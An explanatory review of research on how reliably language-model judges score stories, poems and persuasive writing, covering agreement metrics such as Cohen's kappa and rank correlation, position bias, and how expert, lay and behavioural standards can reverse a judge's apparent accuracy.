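# How Reliable Are Language Models as Judges of Creative and Persuasive Work?

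## What a language-model judge does and how its agreement with people is measured

A language-model judge is an AI system, of the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that scores or compares work in place of a person. Developers and researchers use these judges to assess answers, essays, stories, advertisements and arguments, mostly because human readers are slow and expensive. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues describe three uses in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025): measuring how well a system performs, giving feedback that improves a model during training, and labelling text to build datasets.

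Researchers can check a judge's verdict on a sum or a computer program against the right answer. A story has no right answer, so they can only compare the verdict with what people say about the story or do after reading it. The common ways of measuring this agreement can give very different impressions of the same judge.

### Two stories and a verdict

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, one user posts a premise, others answer it with short stories, and readers upvote the stories they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses these stories and votes to test judges. Each test item pairs two stories, averaging about 550 words, that answer the same premise. One received clearly more upvotes despite being posted later, so extra time to collect votes cannot explain its lead.

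The judge receives the two stories labeled "A" and "B", without the votes. In one version of the prompt, the judge must compare them on imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight, write a brief reason, and finish with the letter of the better story. That prompt includes a sample verdict that prefers B for its stronger imagery and tension. The judge agrees with readers when it picks the story with more upvotes. Fein and colleagues ran 2,480 pairs in both orders and averaged the results.

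Even in this simple set-up, researchers must choose what to ask the judge. Here the model is asked about imagery and tension, while the votes record what Reddit users enjoyed. Fein and colleagues also tried asking which story would get more upvotes. A judge could do well on one of these questions and badly on the other. For each family of models, they kept the prompt that did best on 500 practice pairs, so their results describe a model together with a prompt that suits it.

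### Formats: pairs, single scores, lists and rubrics

The LitBench task is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two pieces and picks the better one. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one piece and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between the two methods. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as competitors are added, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of competitors (10 systems make 45 pairings, 100 make 4,950). Pointwise scoring requires far fewer judgments, but the scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

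A judge can also rank a whole list. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, had models assess 90 poems, 30 each from a leading magazine, from mid-level magazines and from an unedited beginners' forum. When the models saw one poem at a time and had to name its category, they overused the middle one. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 put 58 poems there and none in the bottom group. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, reached a rank correlation of 0.57 with the true grouping on this task (1 would mean perfect agreement in order). When it scored and ranked 15 poems at a time by quality, the correlation rose to 0.87. Some of that gain probably comes from averaging, since each poem's final score pooled many readings. Averaging cannot explain all of it, because the correlation was again 0.57 when all 90 poems were in one prompt and ten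 runs were averaged. Short lists also seem to make a judge draw distinctions that it otherwise avoids.

Any of these formats can include a rubric, a written list of criteria the judge must apply. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, measured what a rubric adds by giving judges the same task at three levels of detail. With the simplest prompt, judges gave a quality score from 1 to 5. The second prompt named a criterion, such as "logicality", and the third also defined the criterion and described each score, from a story "full of absurd things" at 1 to one that fully obeys common sense at 5. For GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest judge in the study, the correlation with human scores went from 0.414 to 0.468 to 0.469, so naming the criterion produced nearly all of the improvement. The added detail helped more on two collections of stories, where correlations rose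 from 0.23 to 0.32 and from 0.19 to 0.34. These models are old, and the size of the improvement may be different for current ones.

A single word in the question can affect a judge's performance more than a page of rubric. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares judges before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Every judge passed a basic competence check when asked which of two stories is better. When the question was which is more creative, the models without this training still passed, but every trained judge failed. Given scrambled text, some of the trained judges kept choosing the same answer position.

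### Off-the-shelf judges and reward models

An off-the-shelf judge is a general-purpose model that has only been prompted to judge, not trained to. Because it needs no extra training data, it is the usual choice for comparing systems or checking a product before release. To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of texts in which people preferred one, then train a model to give that one the higher score.

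The standard way to train a judge on people's choices between pairs goes back to a 1952 method by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Fein and colleagues used it with 43,827 pairs of stories. The model reads each story separately and gives it a score r. The method estimates the probability that people prefer story 1 to story 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model so that the stories people chose get high probabilities. Because the model scores each story separately, it is well suited to training other models, which requires scoring a very large number of outputs.

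Researchers can compare reward models with off-the-shelf judges by measuring how often each favors the text that people preferred. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a test of 7 reward models and 14 off-the-shelf judges on the same pairs of creative texts. The off-the-shelf judges saw both texts in a pair and chose one. The reward models scored each text separately, and a model counted as correct if it gave the higher score to the text that people preferred.

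### Where the figure of 80% comes from

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the practice of using language models as judges to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, then the strongest model available, agreed with the human votes 85% of the time on the first part of the questions, while the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. "Over 80% agreement, the same as between humans" became the standard justification for replacing human raters with a model.

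The figure is sound for the questions and models tested, but there are two reasons not to apply it to creative work. First, only 10 of the 80 questions concern writing, with another 10 on role-play. The rest cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, information extraction and general knowledge, where an answer can be plainly wrong. Second, the models differed widely in quality. On the writing questions, GPT-4 won 61% of its comparisons and LLaMA-13B, the weakest model, won 15%. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and people ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Two competent drafts of a short story would fall at the 70% end of that range, if not below it.

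The 85% figure excludes every comparison that a person called a tie, and every comparison in which GPT-4 called a tie or changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. That leaves 859 of 1,343 votes. When all votes are included and a tie is allowed as a third verdict, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

Agreement with people on MT-Bench has hardly changed as judges have improved. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found agreement between 79% and 85%, excluding pairs that people had called a tie. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, the same judges scored between 65% and 96%, with the newest large models mostly well ahead of the older ones. The most likely explanation is that differences in people's tastes limit how well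 any judge can predict their votes on MT-Bench.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the people give the same verdict. It is easy to grasp and easy to over-read, because a coin gets 50% on a two-way choice. Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would supply:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned labels in the same proportions without reading anything. For each possible label, the share of items to which people gave it is multiplied by the share to which the judge gave it, and pₑ is the sum of these products. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and a kappa of 1 means it is perfect.

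LitBench makes a convenient example. Because each pair appears in both orders, the readers' favourite is A half the time and B half the time. Suppose the judge answers A on a share q of the items. Then pₑ = 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5, whatever q is, and the formula shrinks to

κ = 2pₒ − 1

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge that Fein and colleagues tested in 2025, agreed with the readers on 73% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.46. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reached 58% and 60%. A judge at 59% would have a kappa of 0.18. Guessing would get 50 of every 100 pairs right, so the 59% judge gets 9 more right than chance, out of a possible 50, and Claude gets 23 more. Claude's gain over chance is therefore about two and a half times as large, although the percentages look only moderately far apart.

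The shortcut fails when one label is more common. Norman and colleagues explain that the usual software for RewardBench, a widely used collection of preferred and rejected answers, puts every preferred answer in position A. A judge that always said "A" would then score 100%. Under that arrangement, kappa is zero for any judge that ever answers "B" and undefined for one that never does, because the formula divides zero by zero. Once Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

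Kappa can also mislead when it is calculated from different items than the percentage reported beside it. Norman and colleagues warn that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. But most of the gap arises because their percentage leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa includes them. With three labels and the chance level they assume, one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, very close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues had reported with ties included. It is therefore worth checking whether an agreement figure includes ties.

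### Rank correlation, and the judge that gives everything a 5

When judges give scores, researchers usually measure agreement by checking whether the judge ranks the pieces in the same order as people do. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs of pieces that the judge and the people order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rank correlation converts the scores to ranks and correlates the two sets of ranks, so a piece that the judge places far from its position in the people's ranking lowers the correlation more than one placed next to it. Both run from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order).

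Kendall's and Spearman's correlations are not interchangeable, because they can give different values for the same rankings. Suppose people rank four stories 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge swaps the top two. Five of the six pairs keep their order, so Kendall's correlation is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, while Spearman's is 0.80. If there are no ties, Kendall's correlation is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs minus one. A Kendall correlation of 0.46 therefore means that the judge orders about 73% of pairs as people do.

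Correlation doesn't measure whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that is always too strict by the same amount can correlate highly with human graders and still fail many candidates they would pass. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, gives this example and therefore also reports the average size of the error in points and kappa on the pass/fail decision.

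The opposite failure is more common with creative work. Suppose people give ten stories six 5s, three 4s and a 3, for an average of 4.5, and a judge gives all ten a 5. The judge's average is half a point too high, and its scores match the human scores exactly on 60% of the stories and come within one point on 90%. Despite these respectable figures, kappa is 0, because chance agreement is also 60%. Rank correlation is undefined because the judge's scores are all the same. If the judge gave one story a 4 instead, its scores would still distinguish only 9 of the 45 possible pairs.

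In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, to score 200 short stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, one quality at a time and with a description of each score. Half the stories came from Reddit users and half from five recent language models. On six of the qualities, including creativity and originality, the 100 machine-written stories averaged exactly 5.00. Human readers gave the same stories an average of 3.27 for creativity, far below the judge's. The judge's scores varied slightly more on the stories by people, but the Kendall correlation with readers on creativity was only 0.23. The correlation may be weak partly because each story had only about two human ratings. That does not explain the judge's run of 5s, though other judges may use the scale better.

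### How well people agree with each other

These numbers mean little without the human agreement level, which is how often two people agree on the same items. A judge that matches readers on 70% of pairs is poor if readers match each other on 90%, but about as good as one could hope if they match each other on 70%.

Researchers often pool several people's votes into one label before testing a judge, which can make its agreement with people look misleadingly high next to people's agreement with one another. Suppose four readers each pick the generally favoured story in a pair 80% of the time, independently of one another. Any two of them agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A majority vote of three readers picks the favoured story about 90% of the time, and the fourth reader agrees with that majority on 74% of pairs. A judge exactly as good as the fourth reader would also score 74%.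 It would appear to beat the 68% agreement between individual readers, but only because it was compared with a majority vote, which is more consistent than one reader's choices.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) separates the two effects. It holds out each human rater in turn and scores that person against a pooled label, as it does the judge. It also treats the judge as one more rater and compares it with each person individually. The paper cautions against looking only at contested items, because selecting items on which people disagreed lowers their measured agreement by construction. The judge's ratings were not used in the selection, so its agreement is not lowered in the same way and it can seem better than the people.

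Many test sets for creative writing remove contested items. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs of creative texts that professional evaluators scored for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The set includes a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but a judge's accuracy on such a set applies to cases where experts could tell the difference. It probably overstates how well the judge would do on unfiltered submissions.

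### Consistency is not validity

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict each time it judges the same work. It is valid if the verdict is right, or at least reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos heavy is consistent but not valid. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues take the distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error makes a measurement inconsistent and systematic error makes it invalid.

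Most language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into their output. Lowering it is an easy way to make a judge more consistent. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A high repeat rate may therefore be due more to the temperature setting than to the judge itself.

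*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives an extreme example of a judge that is consistent with itself but agrees little with people. Two small open models each scored 300 answers from GPT-2, a very weak early model, three times. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave an identical score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, yet its scores had a correlation of just 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed almost perfectly with one another. Both the judges and the answers were poor, and only a fifth of the questions involved writing, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

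Norman and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their judges include models that companies use in practice. Of the judges they tested for repeat reliability on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also had the worst position bias, a tendency to favour a piece because of where it appears in the prompt. Both results are possible because a judge that always chose the first story would give the same answer every time. Detecting such a bias takes tests that change something irrelevant, such as the order of the pieces, because repeating the same prompt cannot reveal it.

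Agreement with people is better evidence of validity than repetition is, but the judge and the people may have answered different questions. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues looked at how three papers tested judges on SummEval, a standard set of news summaries with human ratings for fluency. The human raters had worked from one definition and a five-point scale, with several summaries side by side. One paper gave its judge a new definition and a three-point scale, another gave no definition, and none kept the side-by-side procedure. These differences make the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings hard to interpret, whether high or low.

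The human ratings may also be the wrong thing to match. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLJ Cards*, a set of guidelines for using language models as judges, that correlating scores with a chosen reference tests only one aspect of validity. Fein and colleagues concede this about their own test, LitBench. Upvotes depend partly on social motives, and Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, so a judge could score perfectly on the test having learned only those users' taste.

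## Choosing the standard: experts, ordinary readers or measured behaviour

A judge that has learned only the taste of Reddit users may still work well for a website whose visitors share that taste, but a literary magazine would probably want a different judge. The claim that a judge "agrees with people" is therefore incomplete until we know which people. On creative work, the choice of group can reverse the result, because trained writers and general readers sometimes have opposite preferences.

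Researchers mostly choose among three standards: the opinions of trained experts, the opinions of a general audience, and behaviour (what people buy, finish or click). Expert opinion has the longest record. Psychologists often measure creativity with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which dates from 1982 and pools experts' judgements. Most of the evidence favours experts or near-experts over untrained raters, as Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas note in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*. But experts are scarce and expensive, their taste may differ from the audience's, and even those who judge craft well are poor at forecasting which messages will persuade.

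General readers are easy to recruit, and most stories are written for them. But they often agree very little with one another, which makes them a weaker standard. Measured behaviour depends less on what people think they ought to admire, because they have to spend time or money. However, it is slow to collect, and it reflects a text's price, publicity and author's name as well as its quality.

### The same excerpts, opposite verdicts

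*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgements of experts and general readers. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did the same. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated people recruited online then read pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the better written without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own excerpts.

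When the models worked only from instructions and sample passages, the experts strongly preferred the human excerpts and the general readers mildly preferred the machine ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 0.13 for the experts and 1.82 for the general readers, where a value above 1 favours AI. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, this works out as

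odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Solving for p shows that the experts chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57% of the time. The general readers' preference is therefore much weaker than the figure of 1.82 might suggest.

The experts also agreed with one another more about writing quality, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 among the general readers. If chance agreement is 50%, two experts picked the same excerpt about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54% of the time.

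Low agreement puts a ceiling on what any judge can achieve. Suppose a share p of a group prefers one excerpt in every pair. Two members of the group then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which makes kappa equal to (2p − 1)². A perfect judge, one that always picks the group's favourite, agrees with a randomly chosen member with probability p, so

highest possible agreement = (1 + √κ) / 2

The ceiling is 82% for the experts and 64% for the general readers. It is lower if the majority is larger on some pairs than on others.

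Despite this low agreement, the general readers' preference was real, with a 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio of 1.53 to 2.15, well above 1. A large group can have a stable average taste even when its members' tastes vary widely, so a judge can learn that average without being able to predict what a particular reader will like.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The experts reversed their verdict and now preferred the AI excerpts for writing quality. Their odds ratio rose to 1.87, equivalent to choosing the AI excerpt 58% of the time, and their kappa rose to 0.67. The general readers, who already preferred the AI excerpts, now did so more strongly, with an odds ratio of 5.42, or 70%, but their kappa was still only 0.12.

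The experts had evidently been reacting to something in the prompted models' prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like Pangram rated a prompted excerpt, the less likely the experts were to choose it. This tendency was much weaker among general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the removal of stylistic quirks, especially clichés. Their analysis supports only part of that explanation, because the style features they measured accounted for 16.4% of the link between detectability and the experts' choices.

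Because of this reversal, researchers who test a judge against experts need to measure agreement again when the writers, human or machine, change. A judge that always picked the human excerpt would have agreed with individual experts about 73% of the time on the prompted texts but only 42% on the fine-tuned ones. Its good score on the prompted texts would have shown that it could recognise machine prose, which is a different skill from judging writing.

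### What each group responds to

Ismayilzada and colleagues found a similar split with much simpler stories. They asked 60 people, and 60 models from 2024 or earlier, to write a creative story of at most five sentences from three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two experts, both graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience, scored the stories for creativity from 1 to 5. Three models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) did the same, as did 96 non-experts, who scored about two thirds of the stories.

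| Who rated the stories | Average for stories by people | Average for stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| 96 non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Three model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The model judges agreed with the non-experts but favoured machine writing more than they did. They would look reasonable, if somewhat too generous to machines, when tested against the non-experts, but would have the order backwards when tested against the experts. The models also agreed closely with one another, so averaging several of them would not have exposed the problem.

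Ismayilzada and colleagues used six measured features of the stories to predict the scores given by experts, non-experts and models. Experts gave higher scores to stories whose content differed more from other stories based on the same three words (a regression weight of 0.56), while non-experts and models gave such stories lower scores (−0.32 and −0.58). Non-experts and models gave higher scores to stories with more distinct words (0.37 and 0.42), which made no clear difference to the experts' scores.

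Some of this gap may come from how much each person read. The models often repeated themselves. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in their stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. Each expert read all 431 stories and could hardly miss the repetition, but non-experts read an average of about 14, too few to notice much of it. The experts were like an editor reading many submissions, and the non-experts were more like a customer reading one story. Which group is the better standard depends on who will use the judge's scores.

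The experts may also have marked stories down because they recognised them as machine-written, since they identified the author correctly 94% of the time. But the non-experts did so 81% of the time and still rated the machine stories higher, so recognition alone does not produce low scores. A more serious limitation is that there were only two experts, and neither was a professional writer.

An earlier experiment with the same five-sentence task had different results. Harvard University's *Let Me Tell You a Story* reports that stories by people and by models did not differ in creative quality, and that AI ratings were largely consistent with human ratings. According to Ismayilzada and colleagues, the human raters were all non-experts. The experiment therefore does not show whether AI agrees with experts.

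Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suggest that differences between readers explain many of the conflicting results about AI writing. Among the six earlier studies they list, AI writing beat human writing in both that used average readers and lost in both that used literary experts.

Researchers combined five collections, containing 1,471 stories and the ratings of 101 people, to see which features of a text divide readers. They measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, how much the mood varies and how predictable the wording is to a language model. For each reader, they took pairs of stories that the reader had scored differently and trained a small statistical model to predict from the differences in features which story the reader had scored higher. They then recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions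 and grouped readers with similar patterns.

Marco and colleagues found two groups of readers. The "surface-focused" group is mostly non-experts, and readability, sentence complexity and rich vocabulary best predict its choices. The "holistic" group is mostly experts, and its choices depend more on how themes develop, how varied the rhetoric is and how feeling rises and falls through the story.

The evidence for this division is suggestive but has two weaknesses. Each of the five collections used only one type of rater. Critics and writers, for instance, assessed stories from *The New Yorker* and synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron, while business students assessed film synopses by average writers and a small model. Some of the difference between readers may therefore come from the texts they read. The method also measures how much a feature affects a reader's judgement but not whether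 the effect is positive or negative, so two readers could both register as sensitive to sentence length when one likes long sentences and the other dislikes them.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 experts and 131 lay judges to explain their choices between human and AI excerpts in a few sentences. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a text was "easier to follow". The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and whether these served the meaning of the piece. A model judge prompted to reward clarity and flow is in effect applying the lay standard, whether or not its designer intended that.

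Even after a group of judges is chosen, a vague question leaves the standard unclear. In *How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026), 58 readers with writing backgrounds assessed Japanese fiction written by people, by AI and by the two together. They ranked the joint work first for quality and last for originality.

### What readers believe about the author

In August 2026, newspapers in several countries reported that readers prefer stories written by AI. The source was *Bot or not*, an article by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University in *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to a summary in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults in the main experiment each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written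 the story. Because they varied the true and stated author separately, they could measure the effect of each.

Readers rated the ChatGPT stories modestly higher, by 6% for quality and 8% for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). They also gave any story higher ratings when they believed a person had written it. The highest ratings went to ChatGPT stories that readers thought were human, as The Star reported in *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

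The averages for these six stories are precise because there were so many readers, but six stories are too small a sample of human and machine fiction, and three other human stories might have won. Weisberg's explanation is that AI writing is clearer and easier to process, and that the ChatGPT stories usually stated their themes outright. If so, the result fits the preference for clarity that Chakrabarty and Dhillon found among lay judges, and is weak evidence of what an editor would choose.

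In two further experiments, people read stories of both kinds and guessed who had written each, and they did no better than chance. Self-described experts on AI did somewhat better, but self-described experts on fiction did not. Self-description is therefore a weak way to recruit an expert panel, and researchers who want experts to set the standard should ask for training or publications.

Other researchers have found the same penalty for an AI label. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which Chu and Liu swapped the labels on human and ChatGPT stories. Readers disliked stories labelled as AI, whether a person or ChatGPT had written them. Justin Berg and colleagues then tried to remove the penalty by changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration. None of these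 reliably reduced it, Berg said in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

When human raters can see the author's name, their ratings reflect their opinion of the author as well as the text. A model judge that sees only the text cannot reproduce the effect of that opinion, so it will seem to agree with people about the text less than it does. The simplest remedy is to hide the author from both the raters and the model, especially since authorship labels sway model judges too.

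### What people do

Readers' ratings of a story can disagree with their behaviour, so the choice of standard matters. For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked ChatGPT to write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown. They showed it to 654 people, telling some that a human had written it and others that an AI had, then asked how much money and work they would give up to read the rest. The AI label lowered people's assessment of the story but not the time and money they put in, as Abel and Johnson explain in *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*. The study used only one story, so it illustrates the disagreement but doesn't establish a general rule.

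Sales results differ from those of blind reading. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) matched 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction on Amazon to daily sales records. Books with more than 25% AI text made up a large share of the catalogue but a smaller share of sales. The economists Reimers and Waldfogel ran an AI detector on more than 50,000 randomly selected titles, according to Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026). Readers used the AI books much less and gave them lower star ratings.

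General readers slightly preferred AI prose in the blind comparisons, yet they buy less of it. Several factors could explain this. Buyers choose a book before reading it, based on its cover, blurb and author's reputation, and people who produce books cheaply may spend little on any of these. Readers also can't tell from a 450-word excerpt whether a plot holds together for 300 pages. Finally, both market studies depend on detecting AI text. If their detectors missed fine-tuned prose as often as Pangram did, the studies would have counted some of the best machine writing as human.

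Each kind of reader behaviour is a separate standard. A purchase mainly reflects the packaging, finishing a book reflects how well it holds attention, and a star rating comes from the minority of readers who leave one. A publisher who wants to know whether a judge can pick manuscripts that readers will finish would need to compare its choices with completion rates rather than sales figures.

### Fixing the standard before testing the judge

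Anyone testing a language model as a judge should first write down whose responses it is meant to predict, to what question and under what conditions. "Is this story good?" specifies none of these. A testable version is "Which of these two stories would subscribers to a fantasy magazine rather read, without knowing who wrote them?" The right standard depends on how the model will be used. The organisers of a literary prize should test it against experts' judgements, an entertainment company against its own readers' preferences, and an advertiser against measured behaviour.

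The next step involves no model. Several members of the chosen group assess the same sample of work, independently and without seeing the authors' names, and the researcher measures how often they agree. This gives the ceiling for the judge, and it also shows how many people each text needs. A standard formula for the reliability of an average, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives a rough idea. If k people assess each item and r is the typical correlation between two of them, the reliability of their average is

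kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If we use the kappas from the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues as r, the reliability of a single reader, then reaching a reliability of 0.8 (a common target) takes about 6 experts or 46 general readers per pair of excerpts. A general reader costs less than an expert, but a dependable measure of general readers' taste may cost as much as an expert panel. With five general readers per pair, reliability would be only about 0.3, and a model judge could score badly because the human average was mostly noise.

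Sometimes two groups matter, as when a publisher wants books that critics respect and customers enjoy. If experts and general readers favour different texts in 40% of pairs, a judge can match only one group on each of those pairs, so its two agreement rates can add up to at most 160%. A judge that matches the experts 90% of the time can match the readers at most 70% of the time, however capable the model is. Averaging the two groups' ratings into one target would hide this conflict. It is better to use two prompts or two trained judges, test each against its own group, and have a person decide which audience matters more when the judges disagree about a text.

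## Stories and poems: how often judges agree with people

In published tests on fiction and poetry, judges range from doing worse than guessing to agreeing with people on more than 80% of pairs. Much of this variation seems to depend on how much the pieces differ in quality. Judges can tell beginners' verse from published verse fairly well but are much worse at choosing between two competent stories.

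### Scoring one story at a time

Off-the-shelf judges seem to do worst when they give a story a score on its own. Tutone and colleagues reported a detailed test of this in August 2026. Llama 3.3 70B gave every machine-written story a perfect 5 on creativity and five other qualities. The test used 100 machine stories, 20 each from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, and another 100 stories sampled at random from r/WritingPrompts. Neither the judge nor the 115 human readers knew who had written a story.

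The readers saw little difference between the two groups, rating the machine stories significantly higher on only two of the eleven qualities: elaboration (richness of detail) and authenticity (a genuine, personal voice). The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories | Kendall correlation, human stories |
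|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.31 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.01 |

The last column covers only human stories, because a judge that gives every machine story a 5 has not ranked them. The judge barely ranked the human stories either. An average of 4.90 could come from ninety stories scored 5 and ten scored 4, which would separate only 900 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 18%.

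Elaboration had the highest correlation of the eleven qualities. The correlations for surprise, novelty, effectiveness and usefulness were too small to distinguish from chance. With 100 stories, the margin of error on each correlation is roughly ±0.13. The judge was therefore almost certainly better at rating elaboration than surprise, but the difference between elaboration and creativity could be due to chance.

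The judge's creativity scores also seem to reflect something different from readers' creativity ratings. The judge's scores correlated most strongly with its own scores for elaboration and not at all with its scores for surprise, while readers' ratings correlated with novelty, originality, surprise and value. Someone who uses this judge to pick the most creative story may get the most detailed one.

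Tutone and colleagues conclude that language-model judges are "fundamentally unreliable" for assessing creativity without human involvement. That claim is broad given that they based it on a single open-weight model from 2024, which they chose partly because of limited computing resources. They acknowledge that models such as GPT-5 or Claude 4 may be biased to a different degree.

The human ratings were also noisy. There were only 441 for 200 stories, about two per story, and 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, who could choose to read the stories in translation. Tutone and colleagues don't report how much the readers agreed with each other, but low agreement would limit how well any judge could score. If two readers' ratings of the same story typically correlated at 0.2, even a judge that perfectly predicted readers' average taste would correlate at only about 0.6 with the average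 of two readers, or about 0.4 on Kendall's scale. Compared with 0.4, a score of 0.23 is still low, but not as low as it looks compared with a perfect 1.

A second study suggests that the pattern is not limited to Llama. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested seven off-the-shelf judges, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 short Persian literary texts. People wrote half of the texts, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Five people rated every text on six qualities, so the human averages are steadier than Tutone's.

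On the human-written texts, the judges' average Spearman correlation with people was 0.40 for originality, 0.35 for elaboration and 0.34 for creativity. It was only 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness, the quality closest to whether people enjoyed the text. On the machine-written texts, the correlation fell to 0.20 for creativity and 0.09 for emotion.

Modarres and colleagues tried to improve these results by giving judges examples that people had already scored, pooling the votes of three strong models and having models debate one another. None of these methods brought a consistent gain. Simple statistics, such as the variety of words in a text, matched or beat the best judge on originality, fluency and elaboration, so even the judges' better results may depend partly on surface features. But many of the texts were a single sentence long, and a full story might give a judge more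 evidence.

### Poems sorted by where they appeared

The poetry experiment by Sawicki and colleagues produced the most favourable result for off-the-shelf judges. When Claude 3 Opus ranked 15 poems at a time, its rankings had a correlation of 0.87 with the poems' publication tiers, which ranged from a leading magazine to a beginners' forum. GPT-4o, also from 2024, reached 0.82.

People without training in poetry had done far worse on the same 90 poems. Lamb, Brown and Clarke, who assembled the collection in 2015, asked crowd raters to assess it. The raters put the tiers in roughly reverse order, with correlations of −0.33 for quality and −0.35 for skill. Only their novelty ratings had a clearly positive correlation with the tiers, at 0.38. They apparently noticed that the poems from the leading magazine were unusual and liked them less.

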